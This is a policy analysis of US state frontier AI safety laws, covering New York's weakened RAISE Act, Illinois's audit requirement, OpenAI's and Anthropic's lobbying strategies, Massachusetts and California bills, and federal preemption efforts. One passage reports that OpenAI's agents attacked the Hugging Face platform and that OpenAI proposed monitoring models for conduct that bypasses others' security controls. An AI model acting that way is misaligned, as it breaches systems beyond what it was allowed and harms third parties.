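One of Lapowsky's unnamed sources complained that Hochul's redline would make SB 53, which "was always meant to be a floor", "suddenly become the ceiling". SB 53 could not be a legal ceiling, because California cannot cap New York's laws, but the complaint described the redline fairly. Hochul had struck out the main provisions that made the June bill stricter than SB 53, and had offered to sign California's requirements and very little more.

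The bar on release was the most serious loss, because SB 53 has no equivalent. The change of threshold also matters for companies that spend heavily on training before they earn much. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, which was thought to be training large models without revenue. Under the final law, such a company does not have to publish a safety framework.

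A weaker complaint concerned knowledge distillation, which means training a model on a larger model's outputs. The June bill counted some smaller models trained this way as frontier models. One source told Lapowsky that by deleting this provision Hochul had "let China off the hook", since the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used distillation to train its models. But the bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a company that used distillation to train cheaply might have been exempt anyway.

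Bores argued after the signing that the negotiations had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". The final law does exceed California's on reporting deadlines, repeat penalties, ownership statements and rulemaking. But Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, judged that it went no further than SB 53 in substance. They were right about the steps developers must take to make a model safe, because New York's additions mostly concern what developers tell the state and how quickly.

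The power to make rules could become the most important addition. New York's office can consider requiring more reports or publications, including further information after an incident, without new legislation, so the state could move ahead of California on transparency. Because the power covers only information, the office presumably could not use it to bring back the bar on release.

Hochul's defenders can also point out that the alternative to the rewrite might have been no law. If she would otherwise have vetoed the June bill, the rewrite raised New York's requirements from nothing to slightly above California's. Even an exact copy of California's law would have let New York's attorney general sue when California's did not, and it would have stayed in force if California repealed its own. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between the redline and a veto, because large developers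 already had to follow the same rules in California, but this view undervalues those benefits.

It is hard to know how serious the veto threat was. In October, insiders told Transformer that a veto was unlikely, especially after SB 53 passed, but that Hochul might weaken the bill. By December, City & State's sources were more pessimistic, though they were describing a negotiation in which both sides gained from seeming unwilling to compromise.

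Another argument for the rewrite is that similar state laws may be easier to protect from the federal government. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December, two days after the redline. Opponents of such laws often complain that companies face 50 different sets of rules, and that complaint becomes weaker the more closely New York's law follows California's. In Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), Hochul describes the two laws as "a unified benchmark" while the federal government lags.

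But the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White called the same law "another unique state standard" in tension with the administration's policy. If such small differences can support the complaint about a patchwork, New York gave up a lot for limited protection. Similar wording would not protect either law if Congress expressly preempted both. MultiState suggests that New York's law may be safer from a constitutional challenge over interstate commerce because it covers only models developed, deployed or operating in the state. That limit was already in the June bill, so it did not come from matching California's law.

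Dayen saw the opposite danger, that technology companies may no longer need Congress to preempt stricter state laws if they can persuade each state to adopt the same light one. Critics told him the rewrite could also make federal pressure harder for other states to resist.

### How much of the weakening came from copying

SB 53's influence is clearest in the revenue threshold. The best explanation for replacing a limit of $100 million in training costs with one of $500 million in revenue is that California's law used revenue. Hochul's stated objection, that the bill lacked specificity, doesn't explain the change, because the two limits are equally specific. The proposed 15-day deadline and $1 million cap also came from SB 53, although legislators reversed the deadline change and softened the cap.

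Hochul might have demanded the removal of the bar on release even if SB 53 had never passed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which contained a similar bar, when no other state had a frontier law to copy. He gave reasons other than the bar, but the veto shows that a bill with such a bar could fail without any pressure to harmonise. Hochul was also facing re-election, and both sides were raising money for her. Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC each held fundraisers, and one held by Bores brought in $250,000. Her spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions.

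SB 53 probably made it easier for Hochul to sign some version of the RAISE Act and to reject the strict one. She could tell companies that they already had to follow most of the new rules, and tell supporters of regulation that New York was joining California. New York's experience therefore shows that a governor can use another state's law to bargain down a stricter bill. It doesn't show that New York would have a stricter law if California had passed none, because Hochul might have signed the June bill, weakened it in some other way or vetoed it.

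## Illinois's SB 315, which added yearly audits

Illinois's SB 315 requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. Illinois legislators copied the text that California and New York already shared, but restored this requirement, which legislators in both states had dropped. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the three state laws as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The audit is the only major duty outside those three areas, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

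SB 315 had sat idle for more than a year when Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed her first amendment on 11 May 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that it passed the Senate 52 to 5 on 21 May and the House 110 to 0 on 27 May. The five senators who voted against it were all Republicans, according to Dougherty's (2026) *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, but several other Republicans sponsored it. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July.

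The law has two start dates. From 1 January 2027, developers must report incidents and publish transparency reports, and large ones must also file ownership statements. The Illinois General Assembly delayed only the framework and audit requirements until 1 January 2028, although Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) gives 2028 as the start of the whole law. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before its audit duty starts. In 2027, large developers must therefore summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though in practice they will already have one because California requires it.

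### Who the auditors are and what they see

The first draft included little about who could perform the audits. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports Senate Republican leader John Curran's complaint in committee that he saw nothing to stop "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor. Edly-Allen added conditions the following week, and Curran later became a chief co-sponsor.

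Under the final text, an auditor must show competence, including experience employing or hiring people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make any payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and Illinois doesn't license auditors or approve the choice.

Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill, told WIRED that developers might use the Big Four accounting firms or small research organisations such as METR and Transluce for the audits (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.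 The statute also does not define "financial interest". Owning shares in a developer would surely count, but it is less clear whether selling it consulting services would.

Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may require them to work on its premises, restrict their notes and forbid them to take copies.

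The auditors then check compliance with one section of the law, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal-use risks, along with the ban on misleading statements. The 72-hour reporting deadline and the whistleblower protections are in other sections, although Cooley describes the audit as covering the whole Act. An auditor would still examine how a company identifies and responds to incidents, because the company's framework must cover that, but would not have to confirm that each report reached the state on time.

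The auditor's signed report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out. The auditor must disclose its methods and any conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials may ask for access to the report, but the developer can still keep its redactions, so the auditor may know much more than the state. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

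Only the attorney general can enforce the audit duty in court. A large developer that skips its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. A critical report doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, so an auditor's finding of a breach may supply the evidence the attorney general needs. Cooley warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and suggests reviewing which documents legal privilege protects. This risk gives companies a reason to prefer a lenient auditor. The ban on tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result would not stop a company from replacing a strict auditor the next year.

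### Following a plan and having a good plan

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, have a safety officer review the results, and add a particular filter if the model proves dangerous. The tests show that a model is dangerous, the officer reviews the results, and the company adds the filter and releases the model. Users get around the filter within a day. An auditor could still report full compliance, because the company did everything it had promised.

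Wisor made the same point at the signing, saying that a company could do "A, B, C, and D", as its framework required, and still release something risky. Secure AI wants outside evaluators to judge the risk itself and whether a model is ready for release. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to federal securities law, under which companies must disclose the facts and investors judge them. Illinois likewise leaves the public to judge the models.

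The audit is also only as demanding as the promises a company makes. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a typical commitment from existing frameworks: "we may also solicit external expert input". No auditor could find that a company had broken it. SB 53's penalties already gave companies a reason to promise little, and yearly audits may strengthen that reason.

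A framework with no safeguards should still fail the audit, because the auditor checks compliance with the statute as well as the framework. A framework with weak safeguards would probably pass, though the auditor's assessment of internal controls might embarrass the company.

Opponents argued that nobody could perform even this limited check. NetChoice (2026) pointed out to a House committee that the bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" although none exist for the safety of frontier models. It asked legislators to delete the audit or commission a study first. TechNet complained that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety.

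TechNet's complaint would be a strong objection to the audits Wisor wants next, but it doesn't fit this law well. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised takes technical knowledge but doesn't require agreement on how safe a model should be. NetChoice also criticized a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", but the bill the Senate had passed didn't contain that ban.

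Its point about standards is better, because two competent auditors might disagree about what counts as "substantial" compliance, and the statute doesn't specify who decides. The NYU centre replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will create demand for expertise and methods. It suggests that Illinois's emergency agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a precedent, since it already requires independent audits of very large online platforms, as Cooley notes.

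SB 315 does not require audits for startups with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, the group that had campaigned against New York's RAISE Act, called audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. In response to the revenue threshold, he said that as AI grows, $500 million is "actually not that much money", though a startup with that much revenue can pay for a lawyer.

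### Why the audit survived in Illinois

Edly-Allen's amendments postponed the audit requirement from 2027 to 2028, which helped make it practical. The late start can't explain why the requirement passed, because California's legislators dropped a similar one that would not have begun until 2030.

Events in 2026 probably made legislators more willing to act. Wisor testified that three leading companies had found, in their own evaluations, that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. Anthropic had said that its Mythos model was too powerful to release to the public. At the signing, the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, also cited an AI-inspired mass shooting and an attack on a water utility that used AI, but he spoke after the votes, so his remarks are weak evidence of what persuaded legislators. Alarm about AI may explain a vote of 110 to 0, but it doesn't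 explain why legislators chose audits over other measures, such as the limits on release that New York had abandoned.

Most of SB 315 followed the same template as California's law, which was already in force, and New York's, which was on its way. Those parts required little that was new of the companies the bill covered. In April, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told a Senate committee that aligned laws in the three states could create a "de facto national direction of travel". That prospect was a reason to support an Illinois law, though not obviously one with an audit in it. Kudon objected that the audit "kind of violates the principle" of three states following one framework.

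OpenAI could have made the same objection, but *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) lists independent audits among the core elements on which states should align. Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote nine days after the signing that Illinois had "complemented" California's approach. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, went further in the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*, praising the state for not relying on companies to vouch for their own compliance.

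That spring, OpenAI had also supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3444. A critic of that bill told Fortune (2026) that it would have given developers near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement. SB 315 demands more of developers and contains no such protection. It creates no new right for the public to sue, but it leaves existing rights alone. OpenAI may have accepted SB 315 because it expected something harsher if it refused, though that is a guess.

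Schweikert lists Anthropic, Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency among those whose requests shaped the May amendments. The bill had support from developers, but three trade groups (NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress) opposed it because of the audit.

The most likely explanation is that the shared template left only one large addition to argue about in Illinois, the yearly audits, and the two best-known developers found it tolerable. With their support, legislators could discount the trade groups' warnings that compliance was impossible. Illinois is therefore good evidence that a state can exceed a shared template on verification, but little evidence that a state could add a limit on releasing dangerous models, because its legislators did not try to.

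Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, had the opposite worry, that modest standards like these could become locked in as the norm. Illinois's experience is mildly reassuring, because less than a year after California's governor signed a law without audits, OpenAI was recommending audits to other states.

### What the law adds for a developer already covered

The law firm Latham & Watkins predicts that companies already prepared for California and New York will need "only modest adjustments" to their frameworks and reports, and no significant new spending for more than a year. These companies will have to report to another agency, file another ownership statement, and pay a share of Illinois's administrative costs.

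The audit is the main new expense. None of the law firms estimates its cost, which is understandable because the market for such audits barely exists. Latham & Watkins advises developers to look for auditors early, because few candidates will have both the expertise and the independence the law requires. The firm also recommends agreeing in advance on what auditors may see and copy, and documenting who is responsible for safety. A company might, for example, appoint a chief AI safety officer or have a board committee oversee catastrophic risk. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests a trial audit before the first compulsory one, so that companies can find and fix problems before they have to publish them.

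Much of this preparation would be useful in all three states. If a company publishes one framework for the whole country, its Illinois auditor will check the same document that California and New York require the company to follow.

The results will be public, so officials in those states can read them. If an Illinois auditor reports that a developer skipped a test it had promised in its framework, California's attorney general could investigate the same lapse as a breach of SB 53. Redactions might hide the details, and California would still have to prove its own case. But from 2028 California will have some of the outside checking that its legislators left out of SB 53, at no cost to the state.

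## OpenAI's case for matching state laws and Anthropic's for tightening them

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's audits, but they want different things from the states. OpenAI wants the large states to pass matching laws until the country has one standard in practice, which it calls "reverse federalism". Anthropic has backed a series of state laws and bills, most of them stricter than the one before. Both companies say they would prefer a good federal law, and both have changed position within months.

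### How OpenAI came to support state laws

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield AI companies from state regulation. Fortune (2025) reported that Lehane, its global affairs chief, had complained to the administration of "overly burdensome state laws". According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025), he proposed that companies that let a federal institute review their models receive protection from liability and "preemption from state based regulations that focus on frontier model security". The reviews would have been voluntary, so a company could have chosen them in place of binding state rules.

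That August, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI made a similar proposal to Governor Newsom. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked California to treat a developer as compliant once it had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued that only national bodies, not states, could run some tests, because these require sensitive information and security expertise. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the EU code and was already working with the federal testing centre, so it would have qualified immediately.

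OpenAI's letter asked California to accept a company's signature on a framework, though signing a framework isn't the same as obeying it. SB 53 gave OpenAI little of what it wanted, because the law's federal equivalence clause is limited to incident reporting. But OpenAI's post introducing the letter also said California could create "a national model for other states to follow", which pointed towards the company's later strategy.

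In May 2026, Lehane told Politico that he wanted big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard" (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*). He said California and other Democratic states were going to regulate anyway, and the open question was how. His model was data privacy, where industry lobbyists had secured near-identical laws in many states while Congress passed none. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as gifts to the industry, but Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules.

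On 15 July, Lehane listed the contents of the standard: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He wrote that legislators might need other provisions to win votes, but that without discipline the country risked "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws. He also warned states against "mission creep", by which he meant taking on national security decisions and technical reviews that federal experts could handle better.

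The revenue threshold in all three states already exempts small companies from the main duties, so one of his arguments doesn't fit these laws. He wrote that a patchwork would divert money from safety, especially at start-ups and small companies.

Within weeks OpenAI asked for more regulation. In August, after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the company proposed amending SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls. SB 53 would probably not require a report of a modest break-in that hurt nobody, so the proposal addressed a gap in the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes Lehane's warning that people should expect "ongoing, persistent"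 attacks from AI systems.

On 9 September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place" and urged states to "raise the bar" until Congress acted. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills it now supported, and attributed this change to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

He also listed SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI had supported, which is generous to the company. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, told Politico that OpenAI had worked to weaken SB 53 and had pressed Governor Hochul to match New York's act to it. Calvin is not neutral, since OpenAI had subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53, but the August 2025 letter supports part of his account. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom denied that any one interested party had engineered Newsom's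 decisions.

### Why Anthropic wants stricter laws

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company wrote that it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state rules, but that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". In December it published its plan for complying with the law. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that a legal duty means developers' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later".

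In 2026 Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state and local government relations, told WIRED that the 2025 laws were "a really important start" but that "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems. In *The State AI Law War*, which draws on a July 2026 Politico report, the lawyer Tokmakov (2026) calls the company's strategy a ratchet. Anthropic supported California's law, then New York's, then Illinois's, which includes audits, and then a Massachusetts proposal that would go further.

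Tokmakov summarizes Anthropic's position as a theory that each state should exceed the last, but the company's record does not entirely fit that summary. In May, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy* reported that Anthropic was backing a rival to the Illinois bill OpenAI had endorsed, though both companies ended up supporting SB 315.

Anthropic would apparently accept a ceiling if Congress set it high enough, so it doesn't defend floors on principle either. Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, reports that the company asked Congress in June not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, with independent safety tests for the most powerful models. Anthropic disagrees with OpenAI mostly about what states should do in the meantime.

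### What each company stands to gain

Matching state laws would give OpenAI predictable duties. Politico judged that the laws OpenAI favoured would give it a stable legal framework with little regulatory force and little new liability for catastrophic harm. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund Leading the Future, a political spending network that had put well over $1 million into trying to defeat Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's lead sponsor, in his run for Congress.

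Strict rules can also benefit a company if its rivals would find them harder to meet. When OpenAI proposed strengthening SB 53, Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune (2026) that competitors might struggle to absorb the costs. OpenAI had already built many of the safeguards, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic is in a similar position because it published safety commitments before any state required them.

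In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). That is a poor description of the frontier laws, given their revenue threshold. His complaint would be stronger if it were about large companies that are late to frontier AI and have to build a safety programme from nothing.

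These interests are a reason to check the companies' arguments, but they don't show that the arguments are wrong. Both companies will have to pay for the Illinois audits they endorsed. Calvin had expected OpenAI to push for an Illinois law without audits, and said he was pleasantly surprised. Because he is a critic, his reaction is better evidence of a real change than anything in OpenAI's own posts.

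### Massachusetts: from yearly audits to regular risk evaluations

Massachusetts legislators began by copying California's new law. In October 2025, a committee sent forward Senator Barry Finegold's bill, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 2630* (2025), apparently the one that MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025) described that month as modelled on the California law.

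In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate's Ways and Means Committee put a frontier AI section into a much larger economic development bill, *Senate No. 3178* (2026). Senator Rush then proposed an amendment, set out in *Senate No. 3224* (2026). The amendment uses California's terms, such as large frontier developers and catastrophic risk, and its definition of a protected employee follows SB 53's. But it also requires large developers to publish a risk report with an overall assessment of catastrophic risk. The Senate passed the bill with this amendment on 23 July, according to Will Brownsberger's *Economic Development Bill* (2026), a summary on the state senator's website.

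The bill's most demanding requirement is outside evaluation. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, citing The Information, reports that developers would have to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models for catastrophic risk. Unlike Illinois's auditors, these evaluators would judge how dangerous the models are, which is the check Secure AI wanted next. The shorter interval also matters, because a company could release several models between yearly audits.

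According to the same report, Anthropic and safety groups supported the AI provisions in early September, while OpenAI and Google opposed them. Six days later, Lehane wrote that OpenAI had supported "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI accepts audits of a company's compliance but objects to state-mandated evaluations of its models. Lehane's post suggests this, because he prefers that Congress require technical assessments, so that assessors everywhere meet the same standards for qualifications, security and access to sensitive information.

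This concern is reasonable, since an evaluator might learn exactly how a model helps with a biological weapon. It is less persuasive as an argument that states lack the expertise, because Massachusetts would make developers hire the evaluators instead of running the tests itself.

The bill was still pending in early September. The Senate had replaced the House's text with its own, so the two chambers had to agree on a version before the governor could sign it.

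### California returns to audits

California's legislators dropped audits from SB 53 but returned to the subject a year later, and Newsom signed two bills on auditing on 9 September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", meaning an assessment of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Neither law specifies which frontier developers must be audited.

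Illinois does the opposite, requiring audits from 2028 but not licensing auditors. A Californian registry could help Illinois developers find qualified firms, but it may open a year after they first need an auditor. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they would create rules specific to California while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI endorsed the bills on the day Newsom signed them. The legislature had already passed them by then, so the endorsement can't have helped them pass.

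AB 1864, which became law on 30 September, covers companies that make synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that produce it. It places no duties on AI developers. It targets the DNA supply because an AI model's advice on making a pathogen is much less useful to someone who can't obtain the genetic material. According to the summary of the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026), these companies may not sell in California unless they follow a federal screening framework from September 2024 and publicly attest that they do. Under the framework, suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences and verify that customers are legitimate. The penalty for violating the law is up to $5,000 a day.

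The framework came from an executive order that President Trump rescinded on returning to office. California has therefore made a federal standard binding after the federal government withdrew its legal basis. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864* (2026) records that Encode and Secure AI sponsored the bill, Anthropic supported it, and nobody had filed timely opposition by June. OpenAI added its support in September. Newsom vetoed an earlier gene-synthesis bill in 2021, partly because he doubted that a patchwork of state and federal rules was the best approach to biosecurity.

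In the version that the committee analysed, later federal revisions would not count unless California's legislature adopted them. This would protect the state's rule if the federal government weakened the framework, but would leave the rule out of date if the federal government improved it.

| Bill | Status | What it adds | Support and opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts economic development bill | Passed by the Senate on 23 July 2026; pending in early September | Published risk reports and outside evaluations every four months | Anthropic and safety groups for; Google and reportedly OpenAI against |
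| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026 | Criteria for independent verification organisations | OpenAI for; Business Software Alliance against |
| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026 | Registry of AI auditors by 2029 | OpenAI for; Business Software Alliance against |
| California AB 1864 | Enacted 30 September 2026 | Compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders | Encode, Secure AI, Anthropic and OpenAI for |
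| California SB 1119 | Passed by the legislature; with the governor in early September | Age checks, parental controls and audits for children's chatbots | OpenAI for |

### What a second identical law adds

When Anthropic published its compliance plan for California, people in every other state could read it too. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), the plan describes how the company tests for cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, and how it would respond to an incident. If a second state required the same document, the public would learn almost nothing new.

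A matching law does add an enforcer. Suppose a large developer makes a materially misleading statement in the one framework it publishes for the whole country. Once all three laws are fully in force, three attorneys general could each seek up to $1 million for a first violation. The total would still be small, at 0.6% of yearly revenue for a company at the revenue threshold. The greater benefit is that the developer can't rely on one attorney general being too busy or too friendly to act. Lehane told Politico that Newsom and Hochul were sensitive to the risk that their states would lose a share of the AI economy if they passed a strict law. An attorney general in a state with no large AI companies may feel less of that pressure.

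Duplicate reporting duties are more useful when the information is confidential. SB 53 keeps incident reports from the public and doesn't mention sharing them with other states, so New York's office might never see a report sent only to California. A matching New York law gives its officials the same information directly.

Each additional state that copies the law adds less benefit. A fourth attorney general matters less than a second, and a tenth copy of the same framework requirement would add little beyond protection against repeal and a signal to Congress. That signal is a large part of the purpose of OpenAI's plan, because Lehane expects Congress eventually to write the states' common rules into federal law.

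### How one strict state can set national practice

A state law that adds new duties can have more effect outside the state than one that copies existing duties. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) predicts that many frontier developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as many global companies did with the EU's data protection law. Tokmakov similarly advises clients that most software companies can't separate their users by state, so they have to build to the rules of the strictest state they can't avoid.

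How much a state's law affects users elsewhere depends on the duty it imposes. If evaluators hired under a Massachusetts law found that a model gave dangerous help with a pathogen, the same model would have the same problem in Ohio, and the developer would probably fix it for everyone. Filing an ownership statement in New York, by contrast, changes nothing for users elsewhere. A developer could also withhold a model from a strict state. Because companies have that option, California's effect on vehicle makers depends partly on the size of its market, and Massachusetts, with a smaller market, has less leverage.

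For frontier AI this is still a prediction, because only California's law is in force. If it is right, one large state's law could be enough to create a uniform national practice. That would help Anthropic's strategy, since each stricter law could raise standards across the country. It would also partly justify OpenAI's worry, because legislators in one state could impose costs on developers everywhere while answering only to their own voters.

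### Whether copying freezes the standard

So far, states that copied California's law have added to it. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline and created an office with power to make rules, and Illinois then added audits. California has since begun to regulate auditors, and the Massachusetts Senate has voted for risk reports and outside verification. The shared definitions probably helped, because legislators could argue about one or two additions instead of a whole statute. SB 53's yearly review, which the California Governor's Office (2025) highlighted at the signing, also gives California a regular chance to revise its law.

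OpenAI's list of essential elements became more demanding as state laws did. In August 2025 the company was asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a framework other than the state's own. By July 2026 it was telling states that the common standard should include independent audits. A company that wants state laws to converge may therefore accept a higher standard once a large state has adopted it or is about to.

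New York also clearly lost one protection when Hochul's rewrite, based on SB 53, removed the state's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. No state has enacted such a ban since, and every addition by the later states concerns information or outside checking. Convergence may have left states free to ask for more evidence while making it harder to restrict what developers release, though Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 before there was a template to copy. The record covers less than a year of lawmaking. AI capabilities alarmed legislators and companies during that time, so states might have tightened their laws whatever template they started from.

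Matching laws also make it harder to learn which rules work, even if the laws keep getting stricter. CSIS describes the states as laboratories trying different approaches to frontier AI. Lehane also wants states to be laboratories, but "in areas beyond frontier safety", such as education and energy. If every state copied California's 15-day reporting deadline, nobody could compare it with New York's 72 hours to see whether the shorter deadline produced earlier warnings or hasty, useless reports.

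Massachusetts will be a harder test than Illinois, where both companies supported the audits. OpenAI reportedly opposes the Massachusetts requirement for evaluations every four months. If legislators keep it, they will raise the standard without the agreement of the company that most wants state laws to match. They could also settle for yearly audits like Illinois's, which OpenAI already supports.

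## Federal attempts to block state AI laws without replacing them

While states copied and tightened one another's AI laws, Republicans in Congress and President Trump tried to stop them from enforcing those laws. Their first proposals were examples of null preemption because they would have blocked state laws without creating a federal safety duty. Congress rejected a ten-year ban on enforcement in July 2025, and Trump then tried to achieve part of the same result by executive order.

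### The ten-year moratorium

On 13 May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a moratorium on state AI laws into that year's budget bill. It would have barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* points out that states could still have passed such laws, though few would have bothered to pass laws they couldn't enforce.

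The House text exempted measures that promote AI, laws that apply generally and criminal provisions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025). IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reports that House members added the criminal exemption partly to protect laws against child sexual abuse material. None of these exemptions would have covered SB 53, which applies specifically to AI models and carries civil penalties. California could still have passed it that September, but the attorney general could not have enforced it until 2035.

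The House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. The Senate can approve a budget bill of this kind by simple majority, but its rules exclude provisions that have little to do with federal spending or revenue. The Senate version therefore required states to stop regulating AI if they wanted certain federal broadband grants.

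It was unclear how much money a state would have risked. Senators tied the condition more closely to a new $500 million fund, but the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, argued that the wording still probably applied to the full $42.5 billion broadband programme. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version and then turned against it. She wanted Congress to pass laws on children's safety and privacy first, and said until then "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens".

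On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the idea, voted to remove it once the compromise collapsed. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). House leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill but left it out.

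### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and told federal officials to act against the most burdensome state laws until that standard existed. Most of the instructions had deadlines, which most officials missed.

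| Who | Instruction | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Created on 9 January 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days | Not published by 22 June 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Deny some broadband money to states on the list | Guidance on that money still unreleased on 30 September 2026 |
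| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models | Still waiting for the Commerce list in June 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal consumer law displaces state laws that alter AI outputs | Proposed statement on 1 July 2026 |
| White House advisers | Recommend a federal law that preempts conflicting state laws | Released in March 2026 |

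Two of these instructions seem aimed at laws like SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. The FCC was to consider a disclosure standard "that preempts conflicting State laws", and the Commerce Department had to include in its list laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

The funding conditions applied to broadband money left over after states had paid to build networks, and to other grants that federal agencies award at their discretion. An agency could make a state choose between the grant and its AI law, or let it keep both if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasted. New York, for example, could have kept the RAISE Act on the books and agreed not to enforce it during a three-year grant.

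The order barred the advisers from recommending preemption of otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres and computing infrastructure, or the state's own purchase and use of AI. It allowed for further exceptions but did not name frontier safety as one. These limits applied only to the recommendation, so the Justice Department's task force could still sue over a child-safety law.

### Why an order cannot displace a state law

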